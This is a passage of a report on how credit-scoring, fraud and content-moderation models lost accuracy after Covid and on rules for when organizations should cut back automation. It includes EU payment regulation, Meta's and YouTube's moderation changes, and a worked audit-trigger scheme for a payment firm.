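Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) reports a New York Fed analysis in which credit scores rose by an average of 14 points among homeowners who had asked for help and paused their mortgage payments, and by 7 points among borrowers who had not paused. *Credit score transitions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), reports that 43% of consumers with scores of 580 to 619 moved up at least one tier within a year during the pandemic, compared with 37% in a decade of earlier data.

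Part of the improvement in credit scores was real, because people spent less, received government payments and paid down their cards. A lender who saw a score rise from 600 to 640 couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better finances and how much from payments the borrower no longer had to make.

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) measured several kinds of shift in Brazilian consumer credit data and found that from February 2020 they no longer moved together. It suggests that relief measures by banks and credit bureaus were the cause, but presents this as speculation.

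Many US lenders distrusted the higher scores. Goodman and colleagues found that, among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest scores, the share of applications that succeeded plunged early in the pandemic and stayed low through 2020. A Federal Reserve analysis (2022) suggests that many car loans to people with low scores were never made. These people would have accounted for many of the late payments, so their absence may partly explain why so few borrowers fell behind. A lender that tested its cutoff on the loans it made in 2020 would have overestimated how well the cutoff worked.

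### Defaults at the same score

Pandemic relief at first lowered the probability of default across score bands, so a given score meant less risk than before, according to *The Dangerous Myth of “Credit Score Inflation”* by VantageScore, a company that makes credit scores. In an early check reported by CU Times (2021), 4.8% of borrowers who had left hardship programmes missed a payment over six months, compared with 5.1% of those who had never joined one. Among subprime borrowers (here, those with scores up to 660), the figures were 7.4% and 8.5%.

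TransUnion's *More Consumers Migrating to Higher Credit Scores Since Beginning of Pandemic* looked at people whose scores had recently risen and who took out new loans in late 2021. They fell behind on credit cards and unsecured personal loans about as often as earlier borrowers with scores 25 points lower. For car loans, the difference was 10 points. A card issuer with a cutoff of 660 was therefore accepting some people who were about as likely to fall behind as borrowers who had scored 635 before the pandemic.

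Sánchez and Mori (2023), in *The Role of Credit Scores*, found a similar pattern over a longer period. They compared credit card delinquency (the share of people behind on payments) among people whose scores had recently risen above 600 with everyone else's. After the pandemic, the gap was wider than at any earlier time since 2003, including after the 2008 financial crisis. They call this suggestive evidence that the recent improvers were less financially secure than earlier ones.

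TransUnion says that scores still ranked borrowers extremely well. If so, a stricter cutoff for recent improvers could have fixed much of the damage without a new model. TransUnion sells both credit scores and the extra data it recommends for judging these borrowers, so it benefits from both claims. Mortgage models seem to have had a more serious problem for a time, one that moving a cutoff could not have fixed. In *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024), the AUROC of every model tested dropped considerably in 2020 and rose again in the following years.

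Some lenders loosened their standards at a bad time, after pandemic relief had helped to raise many applicants' credit scores. *Rising Auto Loan Delinquencies and High Monthly Payments* (Adams, Bord and Sannoh, 2024) cites a survey in which lenders rejected 5% of car-loan applicants in 2021 and 2022, down from 7% in 2018 and 2019.

Inflated scores don't explain all the later defaults. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022, the share of car loans that became delinquent within two years rose from 6.3% to 8.1%. Car prices had gone up, so people with the same score took out larger loans. Adams and colleagues estimate that higher monthly payments explain about 40% of the rise in delinquency among borrowers with the same score and otherwise similar circumstances.

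### Who is left in the lowest band

Higher scores also changed the meaning of statistics about score bands. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of borrowers with subprime scores fell from about 23% to 18% during the pandemic. The paper calculates delinquency rates for the third quarter of 2023 twice, grouping borrowers first by their recent scores and then by their scores at the end of 2019.

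| Group | Car loans, recent scores | Car loans, 2019 scores | Cards, recent scores | Cards, 2019 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime | 15.2% | 10.4% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Near prime | 2.6% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Prime | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| All borrowers | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

The debts and late payments are the same either way. Grouping by recent scores makes the subprime rate look much worse because the better subprime borrowers have moved into higher score groups, leaving the weaker ones in subprime. The recent scores also separate good borrowers from bad ones more sharply than the old scores do, so they were clearly still useful. Some of this difference would exist in any period, since four-year-old scores will always be out of date.

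According to *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), delinquency rates for credit cards and car loans had reached or passed their pre-pandemic levels by early 2023, and the rise in credit scores gradually began to reverse. By late 2025 the rates had roughly levelled off, although car-loan delinquency edged up again in the third quarter.

*Do Recent Auto Loan Delinquency Rates Overstate Borrower Distress?* (Cheney, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of subprime car loans at least 60 days late hovered around 6% from mid-2024 to late 2025, the highest in more than 20 years of data. But the rate at which subprime borrowers fell that far behind for the first time had been fairly stable since late 2022. The share rose mainly because late loans stayed late for longer, possibly as a result of lenders granting more extensions.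 A lender that used the share of late loans to check its cutoff could mistake a change in how lenders handle late loans for a problem with the score.

### YouTube chooses to remove too much

Before the pandemic, YouTube's models flagged videos and people usually decided what to do with them. In March 2020, YouTube announced that automated systems would start removing some content without human review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains the choice. The company let the systems remove more videos, knowing that some of those videos would be harmless. Limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up.

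In effect, YouTube began automatically removing some videos that it would previously have sent to human reviewers. Removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter (2020). YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. Some of the additional videos removed showed harmless dares or challenges involving children.

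The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. Creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals and had more reason to appeal when they thought they were right, so this doesn't mean that half of all removals were wrong. YouGov puts the number of appeals at about 320,000. If half succeeded, YouTube restored about 160,000 videos, or 1.4% of removals. YouTube reports that appeals had also doubled, which implies about 40,000 restored videos in the first quarter, or 0.7% of removals.

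The true number of wrong removals was probably much higher than 160,000. In a normal quarter, YouTube's reviewers clear millions of videos that the models have flagged. The company surely didn't remove every flagged video in 2020, but if it removed even a modest share of the harmless ones, most of the creators affected never appealed.

YouTube reduced the harm from wrongful removals. When it removed a video without human review, it didn't issue a strike against the channel unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals. Creators could still lose a video wrongly, but they were less likely to lose their whole channel.

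### Facebook loses part of its measurement

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March. Michigan Public (2020) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, warning that the company might be "a little less effective in the near term". The effect varied with how much each kind of content relied on human review. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, reports that the company acted on less suicide and self-harm content in the second quarter on both Facebook and Instagram. People review much of this content, and their decisions help the software find identical or nearly identical posts, so having fewer reviewers also reduced automatic detection.

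Facebook also became less able to check its own work. It could not always offer appeals, so the low number of appeals that quarter does not show that its decisions were accurate. Users could still register disagreement, and the company reviewed many of those cases. It also could not calculate prevalence, its estimate of how often people see content that breaks the rules, for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity and sexual activity. Without prevalence, it is hard to tell whether a fall in removals means that there was less bad content or that Facebook missed more of it.

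By contrast, Facebook acted on more hate speech, going from 9.6 million pieces in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second. The company attributes the increase to better technology, not to the loss of reviewers. In the first quarter, it expanded automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved detection in English. In the second, it made further improvements in English, Spanish and Burmese.

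The figures are consistent with that explanation. Facebook found 89% of the first quarter's hate speech before any user reported it, and 95% of the second quarter's. Users reported about 1.1 million pieces first in each quarter, so almost all of the increase came from content Facebook found itself. The total was still 22.1 million in the third quarter, after some reviewers had returned.

However, a looser cutoff could have produced the same pattern. Facebook published no figure for the prevalence of hate speech in any quarter before the third, when it was 0.10% to 0.11% of views. Because appeals were also restricted, outsiders can't tell how many of the extra 12.9 million pieces were really hate speech.

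### How long the repairs took

The quickest remedy was to switch the system off. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 hospitalization, because nurses said there were too many. The pause also stopped any useful alerts, and Wong and colleagues did not measure whether it helped or harmed patients.

At American Express, the manual overrides gave the modelling team time to work on a new model, which it did from about March to September. Cloud computing capacity was so short that testing one idea could take up to a month, so the team worked weekends, when more servers were free. The team also added features for analysing cardholders' replies to fraud alerts faster, which brought in fresh labels sooner.

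The model went live for 10% of cardholders in mid-November 2020. Staff watched it closely for two weeks, then extended it to all 112 million cards by January 2021. Building and releasing the model should have taken about three months but took nearly a year.

American Express said that the launch went smoothly and that its telephone staff reported no major problems. But few of the frauds that a model approves show up in complaints, and the company published no figures on how many frauds the model approved or how many legitimate transactions it declined.

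By September 2020, YouTube was bringing back the reviewers it had sent home about six months earlier. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, acknowledged that machines could not be as precise as people. Two years later, the error figures looked much better. From July to September 2022, YouTube removed more than 5.6 million videos, received about 271,000 appeals and restored about 29,000 videos, or 11% of appeals and 0.5% of removals (Google, 2022). The reviewers' return is a likely reason, but YouTube also had two years to improve its models.

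Facebook's enforcement recovered quickly in the categories that relied most on human reviewers. Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* shows that actions against suicide and self-harm content on Instagram rose from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third. Actions against child nudity and sexual exploitation there roughly doubled, from 481,000 to 1.0 million. Review capacity was still below normal, but Facebook gave these categories priority for human review. Much of this content had probably stayed up in the spring.

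### One mistake that nobody had noticed

An automatic removal could go uncorrected even after the user appealed. In October 2020, during a women's health campaign in Brazil, an Instagram user posted photographs of breast cancer symptoms. A classifier removed the post for nudity, although Facebook's rules expressly allowed such pictures. The user appealed to Facebook without success, then took the case to the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. Facebook restored the post in December, after the campaign had ended.

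In *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the Oversight Board notes that Facebook learned of the mistake only because the Board had picked the case. The Board recommends that the company continuously check a representative sample of automatic removals, let users appeal to a person, and publish how many automatic removals it later reverses.

The Board thought the classifier had failed to recognize the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese, but Facebook disagreed. According to Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, people had been adding such words to forbidden pictures to confuse Facebook's systems, so the company could not exempt every post that contained them. Spammers had used innocent words in a similar way. Genuine posts about breast cancer were also rare compared with forbidden nudity, so the classifier had few examples to learn from.

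Facebook also said that it typically starts removing posts automatically only when the classifier is at least as accurate as its human reviewers. But a classifier can meet that standard on average and still get a rare kind of post wrong most of the time. In February 2021, the company committed to using more human review where its models were less certain. It was still assessing whether it could guarantee that a person would review appeals against nudity removals, and whether it could publish how many automatic removals it reversed.

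## Deciding when to cut back automation, and who decides

In 2020 the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained, and American Express staff wrote overrides while the model was already misfiring. Both organizations had to improvise, but a firm can decide in advance at what measured error rate it will limit the decisions a machine may make alone, and by how much. European payment law has contained such a rule since September 2019.

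### A licence that depends on the fraud rate

Strong customer authentication makes payers prove who they are in two independent ways, such as a password and a code on their phone. It stops many thieves, but some honest customers give up. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) therefore lets payment providers skip it for some online payments. Article 18, *Transaction risk analysis*, sets the conditions:

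- The provider's fraud rate for that type of payment is at or below a reference rate.
- The amount is within the limit attached to that rate.
- A real-time check has found no warning sign, such as malware, an abnormal location or unusual spending.

The provider must also combine several risk factors into a score for each payment. The law sets no cutoff for that score, so providers choose their own. They lose the exemption if too much fraud follows.

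| Largest payment that can skip authentication | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can exempt payments of up to €250. If its rate rises to 0.08% and stays there, it loses the exemption for payments between €100 and €250 but keeps it for smaller ones. The provider therefore cuts back automation in steps, starting with the largest payments, where mistakes cost the most.

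Article 19, *Calculation of fraud rates*, defines the rate as the value of fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all online payments of that type, over a rolling 90 days. Money that the provider later recovers still counts as fraud. The calculation includes authenticated payments, so a low fraud rate among them can hide a high rate among exempted ones. Suppose half of a provider's card payments by value skip authentication, and 0.09% of that half is fraud, against 0.01% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.05%, so the provider may continue to exempt payments of up to €250.

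Article 20, *Cessation of exemptions based on transaction risk analysis*, sets out what happens after a breach:

1. As soon as the fraud rate exceeds a reference rate, the provider reports this to its supervisor and describes how it will bring the rate down.
2. If the rate stays too high for two consecutive quarters, the provider immediately stops using the exemption for that payment type and size range.
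3. Once the rate has been at or below the limit for one quarter, the provider may start again, after notifying the supervisor and supplying the evidence.

Nobody has to argue during a fraud wave about whether to act. But a rise that begins in January may not force a stop until the end of June, or later if victims are slow to report, which is far too slow for a firm's own alarm. The rate also doesn't measure the effect on honest customers, so a provider can stay within it by refusing more good payments.

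Supervisors can see more than the overall rate. Under Article 21 of the European Commission regulation, providers must record fraud at least quarterly, separately for authenticated payments and for each exemption, and give supervisors the figures on request. A supervisor could therefore see the 0.09% in the example, although that figure alone doesn't trigger a stop.

A card payment usually involves two providers, the cardholder's and the merchant's. The EBA has confirmed that only the provider applying the exemption needs a low enough fraud rate, so neither depends on figures it can't see. Providers that wanted to use the exemption on the first day, September 14, 2019, needed a compliant rate by then.

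### The Payment Services Regulation

The European Union is replacing the law behind these rules. According to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), the Council adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0. At the start of November, Parliament still had to hold its second reading, so the regulation was not yet law. The chair of Parliament's economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text without changes.

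The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the idea of exempting low-risk payments but contains neither the reference rates nor the two-quarter rule. It leaves the details to technical standards, which the EBA must draft within a year after the regulation enters into force. The standards must specify when a payment counts as low risk, how to calculate fraud rates and divide them between the two providers, and what reporting and audits to require. They could therefore keep, change or drop the current numbers.

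Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. If the EU publishes it in early 2027, that means late 2028.

The text is stricter about monitoring than about cutoffs. A payer's provider that can't show that both providers monitored a payment must refund the payer's loss, unless the payer acted fraudulently. Good records of what the model did would then be worth money to that provider. Exemptions are never mandatory under the text, so a provider can always demand authentication when it sees a risk.

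### Banks, card networks and the AI Act

American bank supervisors let each bank decide when to cut back automation. On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance covers validation, monitoring and governance but sets no enforceable standards, and that supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that they can still criticize a bank when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

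The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover when a bank should stop letting a language model settle fraud disputes. Its definition of a model also excludes rules with no statistical theory behind them. A cutoff on a model's score probably falls within the guidance because it rests on a statistical estimate, but a hand-written override might not.

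A summary by the consultancy iason says that worsening performance should trigger recalibration or redevelopment "where necessary", but doesn't say how much worse it must get. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge", meaning that objective experts critically examine a model and bring about changes, from development through monitoring. It also warns that a sound model can be risky if a bank misuses it. One example would be using a score to block payments automatically when it was built to rank cases for reviewers.

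Britain is firmer about who is responsible. In its statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks that use internal models to calculate their capital to make a named senior manager accountable for managing model risk. It expects banks to restrict or adjust models that perform badly, but it doesn't set an error rate for doing so either.

Card networks set numeric limits on fraud and disputes. Visa adds up the fraud reports and disputes on a merchant's online payments and divides the total by the number of settled payments. Under the schedule it announced in 2025, the limit for merchants in the United States and Europe with at least 1,500 such cases a month was 2.2%, falling to 1.5% in April 2026. If a merchant exceeds the limit, Visa charges the merchant's bank a fee for each case, which the bank can pass on to the merchant.

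That gives merchants a reason to act, but it would be a poor warning that a cutoff is failing. In the running example, 0.10% of approved payments are fraud. Ignoring other disputes, that rate could rise almost fifteenfold before reaching Visa's limit.

The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to stop using a risky automated system. Organizations using a high-risk system must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it and must monitor how it works. An organization that has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act treats the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts the detection of financial fraud, so a bank could owe these duties for its loan cutoff but not for its payment-fraud cutoff.

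These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so the original date may not hold for lenders.

### Meta raises its removal cutoffs

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, other than small ones, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but it sets no error rate at which they must change a cutoff. The largest platforms report twice a year and break the figures down by EU language. Common templates took effect in July 2025, with the first reports in that format due in early 2026. Platforms that counted only successful appeals as errors would report far too few, as YouTube's experience in 2020 suggests.

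In January 2025, Meta chose to cut back its automated moderation. It announced that its systems would need much higher confidence before removing a post, and that for less serious violations it would wait for a user report before acting. The company said it had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. In this report's terms, Meta was narrowing its block band because precision might be as low as 80%.

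In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Fewer mistakes don't show that removals became more accurate. If a platform cuts its removals from 1,000 to 500 and its mistakes fall from 150 to 75, it has halved its mistakes, but 15% of its removals are still wrong.

Meta later reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram for the third quarter. That looks like an improvement on the 80% to 90% implied in January, but the January figure was a rough estimate and Meta may have measured the two differently.

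More bad content also got through, at least at first. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09% in the first quarter, and bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta called these increases small, but the share of views that went to violent content grew by roughly two fifths.

Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of this came from the cutoffs. The company loosened its rules on hateful conduct in the same month, so some posts that would previously have counted as missed violations were now allowed. Meta also did not say in its announcement what level of harmful content would lead it to lower the cutoffs again.

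Other platforms made different changes. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that YouTube had told its reviewers to leave up videos of public interest if no more than half of the video broke its rules, up from a quarter. This loosened the rule for human reviewers but did not change the automated system's confidence cutoff. TikTok shifted more work to automation. In August 2025 it put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk and said automation already accounted for more than 85% of its removals.

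### An operating rule for the example firm

The payment firm in the running example could borrow the stepwise design of the European rule but react much faster. Suppose it promises that at most 0.2% of approved payments will be fraudulent and that it will wrongly block at most 200 honest customers a day, about 0.2% of them. On a normal day, 0.10% of approved payments are fraudulent and the firm wrongly blocks 99 honest customers.

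The head of fraud is the named owner of both cutoffs, and a named deputy covers nights and holidays. Any analyst on duty may cut back automation when a trigger goes off. Loosening it requires signatures from both the owner and a risk manager who doesn't report to the owner and isn't paid according to the number of payments approved. Loosening is deliberately harder because people under pressure to approve more payments will find reasons to do it.

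People check 10,000 randomly chosen approvals a month and 100 blocked payments a week.

| Trigger | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 frauds in the month's approval audit | Check 5,000 more approvals within a week | Analyst on duty |
| 21 frauds in the month's approval audit | Narrow the approve band the same day | Analyst on duty |
| More than 200 honest customers blocked a day, estimated from the block audit | Send all automatic blocks to reviewers | Analyst on duty |
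| Review queue more than a day behind | Replace some reviews with a verification step | Owner |

With 14 frauds in 10,000 audits, the firm can no longer be 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.2%. But at the usual fraud rate, chance alone would produce 14 or more in about one month in seven, so this trigger only leads to more checking. If the combined 15,000 audits contain 23 or more frauds, the evidence still doesn't support the promise, so the firm narrows the band.

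The audit would find 21 frauds by chance only about once in 50 years. If fraud tripled, as in the earlier example, the audit would reach 21 about 98% of the time, typically after three weeks. The firm can run the extra audit earlier if the scores or features drift, but drift alone doesn't change a band. The firm should also compare the audits with disputes as they arrive, because an auditor looking at a payment to a fake builder may see nothing wrong.

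The block trigger uses the number of honest customers blocked rather than precision, because precision can also fall when fraud becomes rarer, even if the machine blocks no more honest customers than before.

### What each fallback costs

The next table assumes that a review takes five minutes, a reviewer works eight hours a day, and one in ten honest customers gives up when asked for more proof. As before, the riskiest 5% of approvals contain 80 of the day's 100 approved frauds.

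| Fallback | Daily cost on a normal day |
|---|---|
| Review the riskiest 1% of approvals | 971 more reviews, or about 10 more staff |
| Review the riskiest 5% of approvals | 4,856 more reviews, or about 51 more staff |
| Ask the riskiest 5% to verify themselves | About 478 honest customers lost |
| Pause automatic blocking | 699 more reviews, or about 7 more staff |
| Pause automatic approval | 97,120 more reviews, or about 1,000 more staff |

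Pausing automatic blocking is practical, so the firm has little excuse for letting a bad block band run. Pausing automatic approval for every payment is impossible in practice, and a firm that plans to "pause the model" without doing this calculation won't be able to carry out its plan. It can instead pause automatic approval for one product or country, or temporarily stop taking payments there.

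Narrowing the band is the usual choice when frauds gather near the cutoff. Suppose fraud triples and the riskiest 1% of approvals contain 40% of the approved frauds. Sending that 1% to reviewers cuts fraud among the remaining approvals from 0.31% to 0.19%, just within the promised limit. It also adds about 1,030 reviews a day to a queue that has already grown to 2,743. Without more staff, reviewers will rush or fall behind, and frauds may still be approved but counted as the reviewers' errors instead of the machine's.

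If most of the frauds in the audit scored well below the cutoff, narrowing the band won't stop them. A verification step for the affected kind of payment, such as large transfers to a new account, is a better choice. It works against stolen card details but does little for customers whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay. To protect those customers, the firm could delay the transfer and phone them, but this takes staff time and annoys people who have an urgent bill to pay.

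### The log and the way back

Each log entry records the old and new cutoffs, the audit results and their age, who decided, and any objection. It also includes an end date for every exception, so that nobody forgets an override like those at American Express in 2020.

To restore the old cutoff, the firm has to test a random sample of 10,000 payments from all those that cutoff would have approved. A good result among the payments still approved automatically is little evidence about the ones the narrower cutoff excludes. Reviewers have already checked the excluded payments in the sample. If the firm used a verification step instead of review, it must let a small random share of payments skip the step, or it won't learn whether the customers who gave up were honest.

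The firm restores the cutoff only if the sample contains 13 frauds or fewer. The sample will pass about 86% of the time if the fraud rate is back to 0.10%, and about 7% of the time if the rate is still 0.2%. The limit for restoring automation is stricter than the limit for cutting it back, so small chance differences won't keep switching the band back and forth.

Even then, the firm brings the old cutoff back in stages, starting with 10% of cards, as it would with a new one. The fraudsters may have left because the band was narrower, as happened at Persona, and they may come back once it widens. Until the disputes on those cards have arrived, any analyst on duty can undo the change.
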